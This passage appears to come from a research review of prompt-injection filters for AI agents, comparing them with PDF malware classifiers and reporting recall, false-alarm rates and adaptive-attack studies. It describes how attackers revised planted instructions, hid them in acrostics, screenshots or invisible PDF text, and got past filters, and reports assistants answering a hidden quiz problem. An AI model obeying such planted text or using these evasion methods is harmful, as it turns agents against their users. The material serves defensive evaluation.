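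Thienpreecha and Subramanian also report that the attack file scored higher than its matched variant in all 973 pairs. A working filter, however, receives one file at a time, so it needs a single threshold that works for every document. At the threshold used here, 8% of the variants were false alarms. A higher threshold might remove many of these without missing many more attacks, because a randomly chosen attack file outscored a randomly chosen harmless one 99.8% of the time.

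The detector did worse on some hiding techniques it had not been trained on. When the instruction was an acrostic, which spells out a message with selected letters of a longer text, the attack file scored higher than its partner in only 42.4% of pairs, slightly worse than guessing. With another technique, the attack file always scored higher than its partner, but the detector's F1 was still low because the scores fell on the wrong side of the threshold.

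The files were all synthetic, one page long, and made by the same generator, and none were scans. No attacker adapted them to the detector. Thienpreecha and Subramanian therefore do not claim that the detector would work on arbitrary real documents, and the acrostic result suggests that it may have learned to recognize particular hiding techniques rather than hiding in general.

### Checking several versions of a web page

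Web pages also reach agents in several forms. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether they contain a planted instruction. Most of the instructions came from real websites. Each page is available as HTML (its source code), Markdown (simplified text), an accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use) and a screenshot. The researchers checked that every instruction appeared in all four versions. The collection therefore isolates how format affects detection, but it does not test whether a filter can tell when text is hidden.

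A small detector that the researchers had trained on such pairs wrongly flagged 1.35% of harmless pages in HTML but 7.40% in Markdown. Converting a page to Markdown lowered recall by about 4 points for instructions that openly told the agent to ignore its previous ones, but by 14 to 16 points for attempts to change the agent's role or preferences. Using screenshots lowered the F1 of one general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, only from 83 on its best text version to 79, but lowered GPT-5.4 nano's from 78 to 38.

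A filter can use these differences by checking several versions of a page and flagging the page if any version looks suspicious. With the open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B, this raised recall from 73.70% for the best single text version to 87.68% for all three combined. However, the combined check would also wrongly flag at least 34.95% of harmless pages, because the model wrongly flagged that many when it checked the accessibility tree alone.

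## How do input filters for agents work, and how well do they do on fixed tests?

Most input filters for agents judge a document's wording, not how it looks on the page. Some are small text classifiers. Others use a second language model to look for planted instructions. A third design runs the document through a language model and classifies the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. Developers usually report a filter's results on a fixed test, where the attacks do not change in response to the filter.

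### Small text classifiers

Meta's Prompt Guard 2 labels a text as benign or malicious. Developers can download it in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the values that training adjusts). According to the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card*, the training data combine harmless web text and ordinary prompts with public collections of attacks, attacks that Meta generated, and material from Meta's tests of earlier versions.

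The classifier can read only 512 tokens at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a page for developers, recommends splitting longer texts and checking every segment, which can increase false alarms. If each harmless segment independently had a 1% chance of being flagged, the filter would flag 18% of harmless documents with 20 segments (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18), or roughly 7,500 words. Segments of the same document tend to resemble each other, so the real figure would probably be lower.

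Meta defines "malicious" narrowly in Prompt Guard 2, which flags only explicit attempts to override the developer's or user's instructions. The first version had a separate label for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, but Meta found this goal "too broad to be useful". An instruction planted in a document may only add a task, which the narrower definition doesn't cover.

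Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a hosted service that separately checks users' prompts and third-party documents. Microsoft's documentation lists the kinds of document attack it covers, such as commands to steal data, commit fraud or make the model unusable. For each request, the service reports whether it detected an attack and whether it blocked the content. The documentation gives no recall or false positive rate and doesn't describe the training data, so developers have to measure the service's performance on their own documents.

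### A second language model as the filter

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used general-purpose language models as filters without training them on attacks. The guard model first checks whether a text contains a planted instruction. If so, it copies out the suspicious passage, and ordinary software finds and deletes that passage, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation. The agent can then work with the rest of the document. A wrongly deleted sentence may be harder to notice than a wrongly blocked file, because the agent still receives a document, even though it is missing a harmless but possibly important sentence.

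AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks, and some of the data they retrieve contains planted instructions. PromptArmor's results on it depended heavily on the guard model. GPT-4o missed 0.23% of the contaminated data and wrongly flagged 0.07% of the clean data, whereas the older GPT-3.5 missed 15.7% and wrongly flagged 11.2%. GPT-3.5's instructions included a definition of prompt injection, and without it the model missed 60%. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, wrongly flagged 63% of the clean data. When it reasoned before answering, it instead missed 76% of the contaminated data.

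The test had 629 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal but only four ways of presenting the attack, all widely known. The guard models might also have seen the benchmark during training. To check this, Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the beginning of each sample and compared its continuation with the original. Only 3.5% of the continuations matched closely, so memorization probably doesn't explain the good results.

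### Classifiers on a model's activations

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, ran each document through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and recorded the activations for the last token at one layer of the network. If *h* is this list of numbers, PIShield computes

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

where *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant, both fitted to the training data. It flags the document if *p* is at least 0.5. The language model itself stays unchanged and doesn't have to write a reply, which makes the check fast. If the agent runs on a closed model, the developer can use a small open-weight model for the check.

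Zou and colleagues trained the classifier on 10,000 harmless texts and 10,000 texts with an inserted instruction. They tried every layer and kept the one that did best on held-out data. No layer worked well in a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions, so PIShield seems to depend on the model's ability to recognize an instruction.

A filter can mistake legitimate instructions for an attack, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag documents that contain them. They measured its false positive rate on data such as reading passages and exam questions, so the rate could be much higher for manuals, forms and office mail, which contain many requests.

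The table gives results from the makers' own tests, except for PromptArmor's speed, which Zou and colleagues measured.

| Filter | Test | Recall | False positive rate | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | Direct jailbreaks | 97.5% | 1%, set in advance | 92 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | Direct jailbreaks | 88.7% | 1%, set in advance | 19 ms |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 99.8% | 0.07% | About 1 s |
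| PIShield | Texts with inserted instructions | 98.6% | 0.5% | 33 ms |

These figures can't be used to rank the filters because the tests were so different. Meta measured recall on direct jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the model's safety rules, so its recall figures are weak evidence of how well a filter detects instructions planted in documents. Meta also used AgentDojo, where the larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of attacks at a setting that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%. A classifier from the security company ProtectAI prevented 22.2% with the same reduction in usefulness.

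PromptArmor missed 45.9% of the attacks in Zou and colleagues' tests, a far worse result than in its makers' own tests. Some of these attacks only told the model to answer a question incorrectly, which may be harder to recognize than an attempt to misuse an agent's tools. The choice of guard model could also explain some of the difference.

### What the filters share with PDF classifiers

Like PDFrate and SL2013, Prompt Guard and PIShield extract features with a function φ and score them with a function *f* fitted to labeled examples. The malicious examples are known attacks or imitations of them. Meta attributes Prompt Guard 2's improvement to a training method that reliably gives the highest scores to prompts similar to known attacks. PromptArmor does not fit a boundary to labeled attacks, but it depends on what the guard model learned about instructions and attacks in its general training.

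The main difference is in φ. PDFrate's designers chose 202 properties to measure, so Xu and colleagues could later determine how much a file's 70 fonts had lowered its score. In a neural text classifier, training shapes φ as well. Its outputs depend on the words, their order and their context, so two sentences with the same meaning can get similar scores even if they share few words. But most of these outputs have no clear meaning on their own, so a designer can't go through them and remove those that have no necessary connection with harm.

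A learned φ can still depend mostly on vocabulary. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two neural networks and a model that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs, all on the same 27,093 texts. On new texts from the same sources, the better network had an F1 of 0.988 and the word-frequency model 0.966. A classifier could therefore do well on this test without recognizing what a text was meant to do.

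### Harmless text that resembles an attack

Shire and Kim also tested the classifiers on 872 harmless prompts from public collections, chosen for discussing subjects such as security or the instructions given to language models. The best network wrongly flagged 31.4% of these prompts, compared with 1.2% of the harmless texts in the main test. The word-frequency model flagged 46.2% of the prompts.

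Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. Among settings that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, the lowest false positive rate on these prompts ranged from 22.6% to 27.7% across classifiers. Many of the errors were also high-confidence. When Shire and Kim added 600 more harmless prompts that they had written to resemble attacks, one trained copy of the best network scored 32% of the combined set at 0.9 or higher.

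These prompts are harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so the rates don't predict how a filter would perform in a typical office. Similar texts might be common in a security company's mail but rare in a bakery's.

Shire and Kim added harmless lookalikes to the training data. This eliminated nearly all false alarms on prompts they had written themselves, but most false alarms on prompts from public collections remained. Vaccinating PDFrate had a similar limit.

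Single words can also cause false alarms. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested filters on 113 harmless prompts that contained three words common in attacks, then on the same prompts with those words removed.

| Filter | Flagged with the words | Flagged without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
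| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |

The words caused most of the false alarms for ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2. Lakera Guard still flagged nearly half of the prompts that lacked them, so it must have been reacting mainly to something else.

Not every filter has this weakness. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) presents a guard model that flagged none of the prompts in NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Another model, Granite, flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. A filter that never flagged anything would also score zero on this test, so a developer also needs to know how well the filter detects attacks.

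### Results on unfamiliar data

A classifier can also fail because its training data came from different sources than the texts it later checks. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied this with 105,000 texts from 18 public collections. His classifiers used a language model's activations, as PIShield does. He measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

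The AUC was 0.996 when the training and test texts came from the same collections. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each collection in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out. With three other language models, the AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

A classifier trained partly on harmless emails from the energy company Enron wrongly flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails. When its training data included no Enron emails, it wrongly flagged 17.4%. When PDF classifiers trained on Contagio failed on newer files, it was also mostly by flagging harmless ones.

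Fomin found that a separate classifier could identify which collection a text came from 96.6% of the time. Six of the collections contained only malicious texts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could often get the right answer by recognizing the source. But mixed collections also showed large drops, and seven standard corrections raised accuracy on unfamiliar collections by at most 0.7 percentage points. The results also varied unpredictably between models. When one collection of attacks on agents was left out of training, the classifier that used Llama caught 98.9% of those attacks, and one that used a small Qwen model caught none.

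Subject matter had a similar effect in Shire and Kim's tests. The word-frequency model wrongly flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts but only 0.4% of harmless code. One of the neural networks rarely flagged harmless code either, but it missed more than half of the attacks written for that setting.

Prompt Guard 2 shows how much a filter's measured performance depends on who chooses the test.

| Test by | Attacks | Recall | Harmless texts | False positive rate |
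|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Direct jailbreaks | 97.5% | Private collection | 1% |
| Fomin | Indirect injections | 37.3% | Ordinary prompts and emails | 0.4% |
| Shire and Kim | Six types | 36.9% | Prompts resembling attacks | 15.2% |
| Li and colleagues | None | – | Ordinary prompts | 7.4% |

Meta's narrow definition explains part of the low recall, since only 29% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's collection were explicit attempts to override instructions. A developer who wants to stop all planted instructions would still need to catch the other attacks, because they could also reach the agent. PromptGuard's recall was even lower, about 25%, on the hidden PDF instructions in CrackedPDFs.

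The performance of a language-model filter depends on the wording of its prompt as well as on the data. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B as a judge with four differently worded prompts. On the same texts, its recall for indirect injections ranged from 11%, with a 1.4% false positive rate, to 93%, with an 18.9% false positive rate. The prompt that caught the most attacks also flagged 91% of one set of harmless emails.

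Munirathinam (2026) observes in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that very low false positive rates often come from tests that closely match the training data. In his own tests, a detector that looked for sudden changes in writing style had an F1 of 1.000 on synthetic documents built for the project. On 50 separately generated business documents, 30 of which contained planted instructions, it caught none of the 30 and its F1 was zero.

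One exception is a detector described in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which was trained on Enron emails and kept an AUC of at least 0.9996 on several other collections, including Wikipedia articles. Those texts were cut to 100 words. For full-length documents, the threshold had to depend on length, so even a detector that ranks texts almost perfectly may need recalibration before use.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

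Rare attacks are as much of a problem for these filters as for PDF classifiers. If π is the share of documents that carry an attack, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then the share of warnings that are correct is

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 documents carry an attack, the other 999,900 are harmless, and the filter catches 95 of the attacks. This attack rate is an assumption, and the true rate could be much higher or lower for a particular organization.

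| False positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9%, or 1 in 106 |
| 0.092% | 95 | 920 | 9.4%, or 1 in 11 |

Murray measured the second rate, 0.092%, for PhantomLint on conference papers. For half of the warnings to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 harmless documents. If a person needed two minutes to check each warning, the checks would take about 336 hours with the 1% filter and about 34 hours with the 0.092% filter.

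An operator can reduce this work by raising the threshold (the score needed for a warning), but the filter will then miss more attacks. When Fomin raised the threshold of his Llama classifier from 0.5 to 0.9, the false positive rate fell from 6.8% to 3.7%, but recall for indirect injections fell from 66.7% to 53.1%. Even a classifier with a high AUC can miss most attacks at a low false positive rate. The first version of Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 in Meta's test, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 21.2% of the attacks.

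False alarms also put more immediate pressure on an operator than missed attacks do, because users complain when a filter holds up their invoices, while an attack that gets through may go unnoticed. To deal with false positives, Microsoft advises having Prompt Shields record suspected attacks without blocking them, and considering exempting trusted sources from the document check. Recording without blocking leaves the agent exposed unless someone acts on the record in time, and exempting a source helps an attacker who can get a document into it.

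## Do the filters hold once attackers adapt to them?

People already plant instructions for AI systems in real documents. In 2025, the journal *Nature* found hidden instructions in 18 preprints. In May 2026, a Brazilian labour court imposed a fine of R$84,250 over hidden text in a filing. In October 2026, the email-security company Sublime Security saw criminals use the technique in an invoice-fraud campaign.

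A planted instruction shows only that its author expected a language model to read the document. A job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV may not know whether a filter will check it. To show that attackers adjust to a particular filter, an investigator would need a series of attacks that changed after the filter blocked earlier ones.

### Attacks found on real websites

In the broader BrowseSafe++ collection of web pages, few attackers seem to have worried about filters. Chen and colleagues took 32,187 of its planted instructions from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. About 96% of the instructions in the whole collection are explicit commands, and only about 1% have wording the researchers class as stealthy.

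The attacks changed during the year. Attempts to give the agent a new role rose from 21.4% of the distinct instructions in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026. New combinations of attack type, goal and position on the page also appeared every quarter. Attackers may have been reacting to filters, copying each other or aiming at new agents, but the records aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

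The researchers' collection method would also have hidden any successful adaptation, because an instruction that got past all its checks would be missing from the data. A classifier or a list of text patterns first had to pick out a page. Three language models then voted twice each on whether the page contained an attack, and at least four of the six votes had to be yes.

### An attacker with six revisions

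Researchers have tested defences in the laboratory by playing the adaptive attacker themselves. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences this way, and most failed, usually more than 90% of the time. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 Qiusi Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested.

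*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a far more limited attacker, using tasks from AgentDojo and a related benchmark. The attacker didn't know which defence protected the agent or exactly what the user had asked for. It learned only how often each version of an attack succeeded, and it could revise each attack at most six times. The table gives the share of AgentDojo attacks that succeeded against an agent running GPT-4o-mini.

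| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a text classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI, a text classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter, a language model that removes planted instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT, which mainly restricts the agent's actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence. PIGuard still cut that rate by almost half, and ProtectAI cut it by about 70%. But a developer who had seen only the fixed test would have expected PIGuard to stop every attack.

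The results also depended on the agent's own model. With PIGuard filtering inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack raised the attacker's success rate only from 0% to 4.6%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded just 0.3% of the time without any defence, so even a filter that caught nothing would have appeared to stop nearly every attack.

All three filters did worst when the user let the document decide what the agent should do, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. In these tasks, 46% to 54% of the adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded, depending on the filter. When the user specified the whole action, 17.3% succeeded against PIGuard.

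PIGuard scored perfectly on the fixed attack, but both it and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed by a quarter to a half. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, found the same weakness in an independent retest of fifteen detectors on fixed attacks. At its usual threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless data that AgentDojo's tools returned, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

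When Liu set the threshold so that 1% of harmless data triggered a warning, PIGuard caught 2.1% of AgentDojo's planted instructions. On another benchmark, BIPIA, it caught 95.1% at the same false positive rate, but PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA texts. Liu regards all the detection rates in the retest as upper limits, because an attacker who targeted a specific detector would lower them.

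### A filter that blocked 94.5% of the original attacks

Chen and colleagues gave their attacker more time and more information. It had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, starting with the instruction from the collection. After each failure, it received feedback on how the agent had responded and which part of the goal was still unmet.

The original instructions succeeded in 0.5% to 4% of tasks against each of seven agents. The revised instructions succeeded in 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% against the other five. None of these agents had a separate filter.

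The researchers then repeated the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of the weaker agents, with their own filter in front of it. The filter blocked 94.5% of the original attacks, but it should have had an advantage on these because they had trained it on 29,500 pairs of pages from the same collection.

| Result | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
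| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Agent completes a harmless task | 97.9% | 91.2% |

Persistence alone could account for much of the filter's failure. If a filter misses a share *m* of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

This filter missed 5.47% of the original pages. At that rate, an attacker who made 64 attempts would have a 97% chance of getting at least one past the filter, even without learning from the failures. The attacker still had to revise the instructions, because the agent ignored nearly all the original ones even when no filter blocked them.

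The filter lowered the success rate from 82% to 67% for attacks that had to change something, such as a file or a message, but only from 98% to 91% for attacks that had to change the agent's answer. In 182 of the 194 successful attacks that changed something, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

The researchers deserve credit for publishing this result about their own filter. Their attacker could reset the agent after each failure and see in detail what had gone wrong, which many real attackers cannot do. An attacker who subscribes to the same service could get some of this information, but not necessarily the verdict on each part of the goal.

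### Web agents that work from screenshots

Zhang and colleagues studied agents that view web pages as images. Their 360 test pages tried to make an agent download a file, enter login details or grant a permission. The attacker had a description of each defence but no access to its parameters, and got ten tries per page, with feedback from the defence after each one. The adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

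Adaptation accounted for only a small part of that figure. Averaged over the defences, the fixed pages already succeeded 78% of the time against agents that see only screenshots, and 81% against agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. Several defences never flagged a fixed page.

Adaptation had the clearest effect on SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots. Against the agent with the list of page elements, the attacks' success rate rose from 15.9% to 80.6%. SnapGuard's good initial result had been largely accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of image complexity, which plain borders in the test screenshots had triggered. PDFrate had similarly relied on missing fonts.

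When the researchers also retrained another detector, WARD, on their attack pages, the attacks' success rate fell from at least 87% to zero for both kinds of agent. But it also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other, compared with about 1% before. Retraining Hidost on disguised PDFs had also caused more false alarms. The success rates before retraining match those for the fixed pages, so the attacks were probably not adapted again to the retrained detector.

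### A chat test in which an output check held

In a test by the security company Swept AI and the University of Michigan, a simple check on the model's output was the only single defence that held (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*). An automated attacker chatted with a model and tried to extract three secrets, such as an access code, placed in its standing instructions. The attacker had ten tries per round and used the model's replies to plan the next round. The test covered nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks.

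The main experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own safety filters turned off. Input screening, which combined fixed text patterns with a language-model classifier, failed first, with a serious leak in round 39. Security rules in the model's instructions failed in round 49, and the three other defences that relied on the model failed between rounds 84 and 277. Most of these were single runs, so the exact order may not mean much.

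The output check used ordinary software, not a language model, to compare each reply with the standing instructions and block any reply that contained text from them. Deep and colleagues tested the check alone and in combination with all the other defences, with three runs of 5,000 attacks for each configuration. They counted no leaks in any of the six runs. The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, which would be the number for each configuration.

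The task suited an output check unusually well, because the defender knew exactly which text had to stay secret. It also didn't involve documents, since the attacker was the user. The researchers counted leaks by looking for verbatim text from the instructions, just as the check did, so the score of zero depends partly on how they defined a leak. The paper also recommends tools that Swept AI sells for verifying such defences.

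One result qualifies the paper's conclusion that defences relying on the model eventually break. When Deep and colleagues removed the output check but kept all the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale where each secret counted for 0.3, so none of the leaks contained a secret. When combined, the defences that had failed separately therefore protected the secrets for 500 rounds.

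### Two filters that passed their designers' tests

PIShield and PromptArmor both did well against adaptive attacks in tests by their own designers. Zou and colleagues gave the attacker full access to PIShield and to the agent's model. An optimization program had 100 steps to find text that PIShield would accept and the agent's model would still follow. Across four sets of 100 texts, PIShield missed 2% of the attacks in one set and none in the other three.

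They suggest that the attacker's two aims conflict, because text that makes a model follow an instruction also makes the instruction easier to detect in the model's activations. This is plausible, but a weak optimizer would produce the same result. Nasr and colleagues consider current optimizers of this type unreliable on language models, and say the best-known one is usually run for 500 steps. An attacker with complete access can be weaker than one who has little access but a better search method.

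Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor with AgentVigil, an automated attack that needs no access to a model's parameters. They ran it against agents protected by PromptArmor and kept the five most successful attack templates. PromptArmor missed 2.26% of the contaminated data, and 0.34% of the attacks succeeded.

This attack does not seem to have adapted well. Without PromptArmor, the five templates succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 70% for five templates that AgentVigil had developed against unprotected agents. The search had therefore made the attack less persuasive without finding a reliable way past the filter. Ma and colleagues later found that their own attack outperformed AgentVigil against both PIGuard and DataFilter with the same budget.

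The tests differ so much in what the attacker knew and could try that their results are hard to compare.

| Test | Defence | Attacker's information | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | PIShield | Full access to the models | 100 optimization steps | 0% to 2% missed |
| Shi and colleagues | PromptArmor | Results of earlier attacks | One search, five best templates | 0.34% succeeded |
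| Ma and colleagues | PIGuard | Number of successes | 6 revisions | 28.0% succeeded |
| Zhang and colleagues | SnapGuard | Description and feedback | 10 tries per page | 80.6% succeeded |
| Chen and colleagues | Their own filter | Agent's responses and unmet goals | 64 attempts | 84.2% succeeded |

Independent retests would help settle the matter, but the ones described here do not. PromptArmor did badly in Zou and colleagues' comparison, but that test used fixed attacks, and the two papers share an author. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and Liu tested fifteen detectors, but neither set included PIShield or PromptArmor. Liu also tested two small language models as filters that were given the user's request, and they caught 54% to 78% of the attacks on two agent benchmarks at a 1% false positive rate. PromptArmor works much better with larger models, so this result is only weak evidence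 about PromptArmor.

The PDF classifiers PDFrate and SL2013 also passed their designers' robustness tests before other researchers defeated them with stronger attacks. PIGuard and SnapGuard similarly did well against fixed attacks before stronger ones defeated them. These cases don't prove that PIShield or PromptArmor will fail, but they are a reason for caution about a low error rate against one automated attack, because similar evidence has been misleading before.

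### How strong does an adaptive test have to be?

Nasr and colleagues want researchers to apply the standard used in computer security, which assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. By this standard, the computing power an attack needs matters only if no attacker could obtain it, so a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day is not secure. The researchers also recommend testing defences with human attackers, who succeeded in every scenario in their comparison, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

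No test of this kind can prove that a defence is robust, so Nasr and colleagues think designers should try hard to break their own defences and make it easy for others to try.

Ma and colleagues accept the value of such a worst-case test but object that people often helped create the attacks, which makes the test hard to reproduce or run at scale. Their alternative takes few enough resources for any developer to repeat, and it gives the attacker roughly the information an outsider would have. However, a filter may pass because the attacker had only six revisions.

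Researchers also often withhold the code for their strongest attacks to prevent misuse, so others can't rerun those attacks when a new model appears. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that the only adaptive attack they could reproduce from public code had very little success, even against the previous generation of models. A developer who relied on that attack for testing would be reassured without learning whether stronger attacks would succeed.

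Passing a test also becomes weaker evidence with time. Kurakin and colleagues found that all the models they tested were much less resistant to a more capable attacker. They ran the Gemini models without external filters, so their result is about the models' own resistance. But the same concern applies to any filter tested against an attacker using an older model.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if researchers report how success changes with effort, as Chen and colleagues did. Within 8 attempts, 60% of attacks on their filter succeeded, rising to 70% within 16 and 84% within 64. A developer can compare these figures with the number of attempts an attacker could realistically make. A researcher interested in the worst case can see that the rate was still rising at 64.

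### What a filter does against less determined attackers

The usual reply to these failures is that most attackers are less persistent. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that detectors are easy to deploy and can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, and they consider detectors a useful but limited part of a larger defence.

The data from real websites support this. Chen and colleagues' filter reduced the success rate of the original instructions by about two thirds, but that of an attacker with 64 attempts by only a tenth. It also raised the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each failed search as 64.

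Those extra attempts matter more on a live service, where repeated failures take time and may alert the operator, as they could with PDF classifiers. An attacker who can practice elsewhere avoids both problems. Zhang and colleagues adapted pages to one agent, then tried them unchanged on two others with the same defences. The pages succeeded between 84% and 95% of the time on average.

The filter also hinders the agent's ordinary work, even when no one is attacking. Chen and colleagues' filter blocked 6.9% of harmless pages, and the agent completed fewer tasks as a result. A filter may still be worthwhile for an agent that reads many pages from strangers and often encounters crude attacks, but it is harder to justify for an agent whose main risk is a single attacker with a strong reason to keep trying.

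## What changes because an agent interprets the document?

Filters for agents have so far failed in much the same ways as PDF classifiers. But a PDF reader only parses a file, while an agent works out what the text means and what to do about it. This difference helps attackers in some ways and defenders in others.

### Does a planted instruction have to keep anything?

An exploit in a PDF doesn't work without certain elements, such as the script that triggers the flaw. Tong and colleagues used these conserved features to improve their defence. If planted instructions also depended on certain elements, a filter could look for those however an attacker worded the text.

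The wording of attacks can vary enormously. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 people tried to make an email assistant send a message without its user's permission. They submitted 208,095 different texts, all aimed at the same tool. When the organizers grouped the texts by vocabulary, one method left 92,615 of them, about 45%, outside any group. The underlying ideas varied less, since the organizers sorted the successful attacks from the contest's second phase into 12 families. Even so, *SoK* (2026), a survey of attack methods, calls the space of possible attacks unbounded.

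Zou and colleagues based PIShield on a more promising candidate, the fact that the planted text is an instruction. On this view, attackers can change the words but can't avoid giving an order. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Beyond Instruction Override*. They rewrote planted texts to evade one detector and then tested them against another, and texts that directly stated the attacker's goal remained among the easiest to detect. But the second detector much more often missed texts that stated false facts and gave no order. Giving an order is therefore a conserved feature of one common kind of attack, but not of all attacks.

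Checking the agent's actions may work better than checking the text it reads. However an attacker words a text meant to steal money, the payment has to reach an account the attacker can use. This is an argument by analogy with PDFs, and no study has established it for planted instructions in general. It also has an important limit, because the harmful action may be one the user requested. For example, a rule that lets an agent issue refunds can't stop an inflated refund unless it also checks the amount. In 52 of the 90 test cases that Zhang, Bertran and colleagues built, the attack changed a value such as an amount or an access level. In the other 38, it changed free text, such as the body of an email.

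Comparing actions can also fail when it depends on the agent's own behaviour. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the model takes the same action again, MELON treats the action as caused by the document. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge of it. The attacker could influence both runs, so the match between them was not a conserved feature.

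An attacker may find it harder to change a text's origin than its wording. Munirathinam argues that the defences that last tend to use properties an attacker can't easily manipulate, such as the origin of the content. A supplier can write anything in an invoice, but the software that receives it can record that it came from outside the company. Varying the wording therefore helps an attacker more against a filter that examines only text than against a check that examines both the agent's action and the source of the values in it.

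### The same text can be an attack or a legitimate request

Opening a PDF in a sandbox can show that it exploits the PDF reader. No equivalent test exists for a sentence in the document, because whether the sentence is an attack depends on what the user asked for and who may give the agent instructions.

In a small experiment from November 2026, described in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for a complete answer sheet. The page showed five problems and an optional challenge. A second version looked the same, but its extractable text also contained a sixth problem, a question about the assistant's identity, a request involving a cryptographic signature and a reference to the film *The Shining*.

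Both assistants solved the visible problems correctly, and with the second version they also solved the invisible one. They ignored the signature request and the film reference, and neither visibly answered the question about its identity. Claude noted that the sixth problem was not on the printed page and said it had included it for completeness. Codex said it treated notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions, but it solved the problem anyway.

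Howard objects that hidden text added a problem to the assignment. A teacher who had lost the sixth problem to a printing error might have wanted the answer. The equation is the same in both cases, and a sandbox would have recorded only that an assistant did some algebra. Howard ran each version once per assistant and could not see how either one processed the PDF, so the experiment shows that an assistant can answer a hidden problem but not how often this happens.

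Many ordinary documents, such as forms and to-do lists, contain instructions that an agent should follow. Techdirt quoted Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge, warning that an AI tool might not distinguish directions in a court's standing order from those a party had hidden in a filing. Both sets of directions could have exactly the same wording, but only the court has the authority to give them.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested filters on 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In one email, the clause claimed that someone had already authorized the assistant to act, and in the other, it made a neutral request. Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.43 at telling the two apart, and Prompt Guard 2 had an AUC of 0.59, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The test was hard for Prompt Guard 2 because the emails contained no explicit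 attempts to override instructions.

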